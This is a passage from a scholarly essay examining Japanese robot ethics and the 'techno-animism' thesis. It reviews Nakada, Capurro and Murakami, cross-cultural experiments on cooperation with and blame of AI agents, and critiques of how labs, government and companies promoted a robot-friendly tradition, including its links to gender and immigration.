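In *Robots in Japanese cultural Ba as reflecting the phenomena of Ichinyo (oneness)* (2014), Makoto Nakada, a scholar of information ethics at the University of Tsukuba, uses the word *Ba* ("place") for the setting in which persons meet things as well as other persons. In *Robots seen from the perspectives of Japanese culture, philosophy, ethics and aida* (2019), he draws on Watsuji and other Japanese thinkers to describe a "oneness" of people and things, which he contrasts with the Western separation of subject and object. A shared care robot fits his account, because nobody has to own a thing for it to belong to the place. But his idea covers so much that we learn little from it about robots in particular. In a later paper, *Rediscovery of an Existential-Cultural-Ethical Horizon to Understand the Meanings of Robots, AI*, he finds ethical meaning even in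 a ten-yen coin, since the way people spend small sums reflects their character.

The same paper reports a December 2016 survey of 600 people aged 25 to 44 in north-eastern Japan. Nakada correlated traditional views, such as the beliefs that people have a destiny or that wealth corrupts, with opinions about robots and self-driving cars. He takes the correlations as a sign that robots enter people's lives through an "in-between place" where such meanings meet. The correlations suggest caution more than friendliness. The belief that wealth corrupts correlated at 0.44 with concern about responsibility for self-driving cars, but its correlation with giving robots rights was only 0.05 and not significant. None of the ten traditional views correlated with robot rights above 0.24. Some people also agree with most statements in a questionnaire, which would produce positive correlations by itself.

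Capurro put the philosophical objection to Nakada in their published conversation, *An Intercultural Dialogue on Roboethics* (Nakada and Capurro, 2013). He granted that robots fit more easily into the Japanese Ba, because Japanese people do not see them as a threat. But he argued that a robot is a "what" and not a "who", because it does not share a world with others or know that it will die. He said that discussing a robot's autonomy and responsibility as if it were a self means dealing with "an imaginary problem". Nakada agreed that humans differ from robots in this respect. Capurro's argument allows a robot to be present in the Ba, but not as one of the people who meet there.

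In *&lt;Kijin Ba&gt;'s &lt;Rinri&gt; and Social Responsibility*, Murakami (2025) sees an ethical problem when people with a rinri of aidagara (betweenness) interact with machines that seem human but are not. Kitano, by contrast, treated the same ethics as a reason for confidence. Murakami fears for Japan's future as a robot power because it lacks an ethical code of conduct, and he proposes the "Kijin Ba" as a place for humans and humanlike machines to interact. He also writes that nobody has yet studied the rinri of robots in its cultural context, which overlooks both Kitano and Nakada.

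His second paper of that year, *A "Chu Rin" of a &lt;Kousou Ba&gt;*, extends the idea to AI-generated figures that people meet through virtual reality or holograms. He argues that the dead have had a place alongside the living in Japan since ancient times, and that the ethics of these technologies there therefore differs entirely from that of other countries. He seems to overstate the difference, since people elsewhere also speak to their dead and visit their graves. But comparing these figures to the dead does avoid Kitano's difficulty with ownership, since people don't own their ancestors.

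### How people treat machines in experiments

Several experiments have examined whether Japanese people treat machines as partners. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 people in the United States from an earlier study. Each participant played one of two games once, for money, with either a person or an AI agent. The researchers made the agent cooperate as often as human players had.

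In the Trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and a selfish outcome of 100 points for themselves and none for the first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but a player who expects the other to cooperate earns more by defecting. If the other player defects, a player gets 30 points for defecting too and none for cooperating.

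The second player in the Trust game faces the clearest ethical choice, because the partner has already shown trust and cannot retaliate in a later round. In Japan, 66 per cent of second players rewarded a human partner's trust and 56 per cent rewarded an AI's. In the United States, the figures were 75 and 34 per cent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese players cooperated at almost the same rate with humans and with AI (41 and 42 per cent), while 49 per cent of American players cooperated with humans and 36 per cent with AI.

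Japanese players who had exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans who had done so, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a human (1.5), while Japanese players felt about equally guilty in both cases.

Karpus and colleagues conclude that the readiness to exploit machines is absent in Japan. This goes too far, because the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one they observed there in how people treated humans and AI. There is better evidence that the Japanese exploited AI less than Americans did, but it comes from the Trust game. The difference between the countries in the Prisoner's Dilemma was not significant.

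It is still the most favourable behavioural result for Kitano's general picture, but it does not test her explanation. Karpus and colleagues mention animism as a reason others give for Japanese kindness to robots, but did not measure it. They recorded how religious the participants were and found no systematic link with cooperation. The AI was also not the participant's own, and the researchers were deliberately studying machines that act for someone else. An ethics that begins with an owner's care for a robot does not predict fairness to a stranger's machine. They also suggest, without testing it, that Japanese players may have been thinking of a person who stood to gain or lose by the AI's result, which fits the idea of a borrowed role better.

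An earlier experiment, reported in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2019), found no such difference between the countries. In it, 477 people in Japan and 468 in the United States played twenty rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants believed that their partner was either a person or a machine, but it was always a computer script with a virtual face. When the face seemed to be from the other country, participants cooperated in 41 per cent of rounds with supposed humans and 34 per cent with machines. When it seemed to be from their own country, the gap disappeared. These results did not differ significantly between Japanese and American participants.

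The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, since even a selfish player has reason to cooperate over twenty rounds, and a face gives people something to respond to. But the Japanese participants' fairness to machines evidently depended on the situation, and most of all on the partner's expressions. Participants cooperated in about 45 per cent of rounds with partners who smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting them, compared with 29 per cent for partners who did the reverse. Kitano argues that the owner's manner creates the relationship, but in this experiment the machine's apparent manner had a large effect.

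Her expectation that robots will behave ethically also implies that people will judge them when they do not. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, gave Japanese and American participants a story in which four miners are about to die on a runaway train. A repairman or a repair robot can save them by opening a chute, which will kill another miner. In the main comparison, 18.7 per cent of the Japanese and 25.1 per cent of the Americans rejected the robot as a target of moral judgment, for instance because it was "just a robot" or because its designers were to blame. The Japanese participants were students averaging 21 years old, while the Americans were online workers averaging 37, so age may explain part of this small difference.

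Among those who judged the robot, the pattern of blame was the same in both countries. People blamed the robot and the human about equally for opening the chute, but blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing (23.7 compared with 14.3 on the blame scale). Japanese participants also rated robots as more capable of feelings such as fear and pain, but these ratings did not predict who was willing to judge a robot. Most participants in both countries were willing to judge a robot that had no owner in the story and no history of good treatment.

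## Japan and the West: how Kitano's thesis is used in AI ethics and governance

Kitano ended her 2006 article with a forecast about regulation. She wrote that Japan was defining practical guidelines for social robots, and that the resulting laws would not mention spirits. But she thought people might easily accept autonomous robots because they believed in a robot's spirit, which would make the guidelines easier to prepare.

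The first part of the forecast is probably right, since a safety ordinance in any country is unlikely to mention spirits. The second part is less certain. A public that likes robots may put up less resistance to rules that allow them into homes and streets, but it puts less pressure on officials to write any rules. Public affection for robots also doesn't determine what a guideline should contain, such as how hard a robot's arm may press against a person and who pays if it exceeds that limit.

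The 2005 Aichi Expo suggests that rules can serve to protect public acceptance of robots, whereas Kitano, a year later, expected acceptance to come first and make the rules easier. According to Šabanović, in *Inventing Japan’s ‘robotics culture’*, more than 22 million people visited the Expo, where about a hundred different robots appeared, some of them cleaning, giving directions or looking after children. A robotics association and a government development agency wrote special safety guidelines to prevent mishaps that might "hinder a healthy penetration of robots into human lives", evidently because they thought the public's goodwill was fragile.

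Kureha accepts that friendliness to machines might ease their introduction, but he finds no proof that it does. People often credit the habit of naming robots for the smooth introduction of industrial robots in Japanese factories in the 1980s. He also cites lifetime employment as an explanation, because workers who expect to keep their jobs have little reason to fear a machine. If that is right, robots introduced after lifetime employment has broken down could meet opposition whatever people believe about spirits.

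### Who cites Kitano, and for what

Scholars have made more use of Kitano's contrast between Japan and the West than of her forecast. Šabanović mentions her only briefly, as an example of cultural explanation, but Okamoto discusses her at more length in his survey of Japanese robot ethics. He reports that her 2005 paper answered a European roboticist who had complained that Japanese researchers had no adequate opinion on the ethics of their own work. The European called this Japan's shortcoming. Kitano replied that Japan was different, not deficient, and gave three reasons:

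- Japan took in Western technology in the nineteenth century as a form of enlightenment, so no movement like the English Luddites took root.
- Japanese children grew up with friendly robots in comics and cartoons such as *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon*.
- Japan's lead in industrial robots, with a market almost three times the size of the American or German one, made people there feel closer to robots.

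None of these reasons requires a belief in spirits, and the more they explain, the less the 2006 article's animism is needed as an explanation.

Okamoto sees some promise in Kitano's approach. In Kitano's account, European robot ethics focuses on how to control dangerous robots, while a Japanese robot ethics could focus on how people and robots might form a community. Okamoto contrasts her with the philosopher Masayoshi Shibata, who is also Japanese. Shibata doubts that robots can join the human moral community, because they do not share conditions of human life such as birth, death and reproduction.

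The survey also contains evidence against Kitano, who wrote that Japan was unlikely to have much philosophical discussion of what robots and humans are. Natsuhiko Yoshida had published a book on the philosophy of robots in 1971, in which he worried that a robot with a mind would leave no room for anything transcendent in the human mind. In 1998 Masao Kurosaki argued that only the people who make and use robots need an ethics, just as the owner answers for a dog that bites. This is very close to Veruggio's position, so the view is found in Japan as well as in the West. Foreign colleagues may not have known this work. Patrick Lin, an editor of the 2011 collection *Robot Ethics*, told a newspaper that he had wanted Japanese contributors but could not find any.

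Kitano's ideas also reached AI ethicists through Wright's summary of her other paper. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reprinted Wright's text in its *State of AI Ethics Report* of February 2022. Kitano's 2006 article explains why Japanese people accept robots, whereas Wright recommends their attitude to everyone. He argues that technology is here to stay, so people should respect it and use it to benefit their community. His link to Ubuntu supports this advice.

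Wright presents rinri as gentler than Kitano's 2006 article does. He leaves out the public condemnation of the hostage Koda and mentions only Koda's apology for disturbing the social peace. He also says that people and tools depend on each other, because the tool needs a human for its soul and the human needs the tool for the task, whereas Kitano wrote that only the owner can create the relationship. Some of these differences may come from the paper he was summarising, but a reader who knows Kitano only through Wright would not learn that rinri can be used to silence people.

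Other works on AI ethics draw the same contrast. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* quotes the researcher Danit Gal, who traces the Japanese view of robots as more than tools to animism in Shinto and Buddhism. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) also mentions the Shinto explanation, but adds that most Japanese families are rather unwilling to let robots care for elderly relatives and prefer human care.

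The contrast between Japan and the West has been used to challenge rules for robots. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council published principles of robotics that treat robots as simply tools, if very special ones, and hold humans always responsible for what robots do. Kureha recounts the ethicist David Gunkel's objection that this seems right from a Western point of view but not from others, such as Japan's. If he is right, an international standard modelled on the British principles would impose one culture's view on the rest.

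Kitano's article gives Gunkel less support than one might expect. She herself calls the robot a tool, and the Japanese people she describes expect robots to be safe and useful tools. Her view would not stop a court from holding the manufacturer responsible. She is more at odds with another British principle, which requires a robot's nature as a machine to be transparent. Its drafters worried that manufacturers would exploit a user's attachment, for example by claiming that the robot has needs that cost money to meet. An owner who senses a spirit in the robot would be especially easy to exploit in this way.

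### How laboratories, government and companies promoted the tradition

Kitano and the writers who share her explanation treat friendliness to robots as something that Japanese engineers and officials inherited from their culture. Historical research casts doubt on this. Ito (2010), in *Vor Astro Boy* ("Before Astro Boy"), shows that the highly intelligent mechanical robot, able to make its own moral judgments, came to dominate Japanese comics only after the Second World War. Šabanović adds, from other work by Ito, that popular images of the 1930s showed threatening robots arriving from abroad. Exhibitions now present the mechanical dolls of the Edo period as the ancestors of Japanese robots, but the dolls had fallen into relative obscurity before the 1960s, when people took a new interest in them and cited them as evidence against the claim that Japan had taken its technology from elsewhere.

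Šabanović saw laboratories make this kind of connection. In 2005 she spent four months at a national research institute in Tsukuba, where a humanoid called HRP-2 performed a traditional folk dance. The stated purpose was to preserve such dances in case no human performers remained. The engineers gave her more practical reasons. They had spent two years building the robot and six years testing commercial uses with industrial partners, without success. It could not yet work on building sites or wash dishes, so they treated dancing as a first step towards solving its technical problems. A group of country hotels offered to buy it as an attraction. The government hoped that projects combining culture and technology would help the public accept new machines.

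In this case, the engineers added the tradition to a general-purpose machine they had already built. They chose which parts of Japanese culture to use. They considered modelling the robot's body on Astro Boy, but his slim shape was technically difficult to build, and they feared people would object to making a boy work. Šabanović interviewed engineers in English, and they knew she was comparing Japan with the United States, which may have encouraged them to talk about culture. But she found the same themes in their publications and daily work.

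Šabanović quotes Takanishi as saying that Japanese people treat anything in the universe as if it had a soul, which he connects with how their brains process natural sounds. His laboratory helped to build Kiyomori, the humanoid in Kitano's shrine example, so the example is weak evidence of what people outside robotics believe.

The government's role is clearest in care for the elderly. Cosima Wagner, a German scholar of Japan, notes in *Robotopia Nipponica* (Wagner 2008) that official strategy papers named next-generation robots among the seven most important industries for Japan's future. In a later interview, *Japan auf dem Weg zu einer Roboter-Gesellschaft* ("Japan on the Way to a Robot Society?") (Prochaska-Meyer and Wagner 2022), she says planners reasoned that an ageing country short of carers needed robots, but did not look closely at the daily work of care. She adds that their forecasts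 for the care-robot market all failed, and that public support then shifted from humanoid nurses to simpler aids, which kept the name "robot" because it sounded modern. In 2020 she photographed a wheeled walking frame labelled "Robot Assist Walker" in a care-equipment centre in Kanazawa. The number of care robots may therefore be a poor measure of how readily Japan accepts robots, since it may include walking frames.

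Wagner and her colleagues interviewed staff in Kanazawa that year. Some said bluntly that the development of care robots ignored what they needed, and one suggested that engineers should first volunteer in a care home for a month. But they saw a use for robots in conversation, because they considered robots patient. The interviews covered only a few institutions in one city, and the team could not interview the residents. Wagner also says correcting the image of a robot-loving Japan has become something of a mission for her. Her evidence shows a gap between policy and care work but does not measure how common the staff's views are.

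She gives another example that bears on Kitano's confidence in safe robots. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, Japan had no robots of its own that could work reliably in the damaged reactors, and American ones went in. Japanese engineers had built prototypes earlier, but the wish to appear confident in nuclear power held back their development, because spending money on them would have implied that it was not safe.

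The anthropologist Fabio Gygi examines how scholars and companies turn individual machines into evidence of a national belief. His example in *Robot Companions* is a robot priest at a cemetery in Yokohama, which several scholars have used to illustrate a Shinto openness to machines, although the robot was Buddhist. The people behind it explained it to a journalist in commercial terms, saying that it never forgot an anniversary, made no mistakes and provided its service free. Gygi concedes that a business motive does not rule out a religious one. But he concludes that techno-animism is mainly a belief about what other people believe, and that scholars who contrast "ancient" animism with its modern form reproduce the government's branding of Japan as a robot kingdom.

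He also points out that factories widely held consecration ceremonies for new robots in the early 1980s but dropped them as robots became more numerous. If the ceremonies had expressed a settled belief in the spirits of tools, more robots would probably have led to more ceremonies, although factories may also have stopped because of the cost.

### Gender and immigration

Kureha's third objection is that praising a Japanese way of relating to robots can draw attention away from problems in how Japan develops them. This objection does not depend on whether techno-animism exists. He relies on research by the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who found that Japanese roboticists who gave their robots a gender tended to copy conventional ideas of men's and women's work without noticing. When she asked about women's employment, a subject Japanese women had good reason to want discussed, some of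 the roboticists cut her off by saying that this was a Western way of thinking.

According to The American Interest, the share of Japanese women in the labour force was 55 per cent in 1965 and 49 per cent in 2006, while it had risen markedly in many other industrial countries, and many commentators saw robots as a way to raise the birth rate without changing the status of women. On the website CaMP Anthropology, Robertson gives a non-religious reason for this conservatism. Robots are so expensive that their makers depend on the state and large companies, and the machines tend to reflect those sponsors' priorities.

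Her best-known example on immigration is PARO, a therapy robot in the form of a seal. The city of Nanto gave it a family register, the official record of a Japanese household, which listed its Japanese inventor as the father. Foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades cannot have one unless they become citizens. Šabanović describes the document as a birth certificate in the style of a family register and says that every PARO comes with one, so it was presumably a publicity gesture without legal effect. A roboticist she interviewed said that bringing in people of other nationalities made the Japanese nervous, and that this was one reason for the success of robots in Japan.

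Gygi makes a similar connection in national policy. He reports that Shinzo Abe pledged 2.39 billion yen (about 21 million dollars) for nursing-care robots in 2012. He interprets the pledge as part of a policy against immigration, since successful robots would make the mainly Filipino nurses unnecessary. The sum is too small to show that the government expected this.

Kitano's article discusses neither women's work nor immigration, and Kureha infers the danger of distraction without measuring it. People can also accept the cultural explanation and still see the politics. Gygi criticises Robertson herself for repeating in several articles that Shinto makes robots living things. Kureha's objection applies to Kitano most clearly where she denies that the lack of ethical discussion in government robot projects is a bad sign. In those projects, someone could have asked whose work the robots would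 replace and who had decided that they should.

### A promoted tradition in use

A tradition can affect what people do even if officials and companies have promoted it. Astro Boy dates only from the post-war years, but the engineer Yōji Umetani, quoted in Wagner's *Der Astro Boy-Diskurs*, writes that Japan's leading roboticists have dreamed of the character since middle school and studied robotics for that reason.

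Gray's Stanford master's thesis, *Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (2026), makes this reply to Šabanović and Robertson directly. Gray thinks critics have mostly taken apart what roboticists say about culture, and instead examines what people build with such ideas. Some of Gray's interviewees attributed their openness to robots to Shinto, Buddhism or cartoons. Gray treats these explanations as "cultural vocabularies" that particular communities use to understand and justify their work, not as evidence of a single Japanese worldview.

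One of the communities is Robot Friendly, a scheme founded by Tomomi Ota, who has lived with the humanoid robot Pepper since 2014. Since 2020 it has certified cafés, hotels and shops that welcome robots, which display a blue sticker to show that customers may bring their robots inside. Its ambassador is an older man in Tokyo who took in a LOVOT, a small robot designed for affection, during the pandemic. At first he worried that he would not be able to keep loving it, but four years later he could not imagine life without it. When Gray asked whether it had a heart, he said he felt one, but understood that a computer had created it.

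This is close to what Kitano described. The attachment grew over years of shared life, and the owner does not confuse what he feels with a human mind. The scheme also comes closest to her forecast, since affection for robots led people to draw up practical rules for them. But Robot Friendly began because owners were afraid to take their robots out, not knowing whether a café would welcome them or other customers would complain. Owners would not need the sticker if Japanese society accepted robots as easily as Kitano thought. Also, the enthusiasts and developers Gray studied are not typical of the public, and Gray used to work at the robot company 1X Robotics.

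Such attachment does not always depend on harmony either. Gygi retells an incident at a meeting of Aibo owners, where one of the robot dogs tore a paper screen by pushing its head through it. The developers would have blamed a sensor, but the owner saw a mischievous and reckless personality. The dog seemed most alive when it misbehaved, whereas Kitano connected a tool's spirit with harmony between the tool and its owner.

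Pluralists, who want AI ethics to draw on more than Western philosophy, can also reply that they value Japanese ideas without claiming that the Japanese love robots. *From Interiority to Interaction* (2025), for instance, uses Japanese cultures to shift the debate about artificial partners from what happens inside a machine to how it interacts with people. Capurro goes further in his dialogue with Nakada, where he gives his impression that the Western debate, with its division between subject and object, is irrelevant to people in Japan. That would defeat the pluralists' purpose, because if each side's ethics applied only at home, neither would have a reason to listen to the other.

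It also does not fit what people in Japan ask about robots. In Kanazawa, care staff told Wagner's team that they were uneasy about sensors that monitor residents and wanted to know who would store the data. A German care home could also adopt Kitano's concern with relationships and judge a robot partly by whether residents still talk to one another after it arrives.
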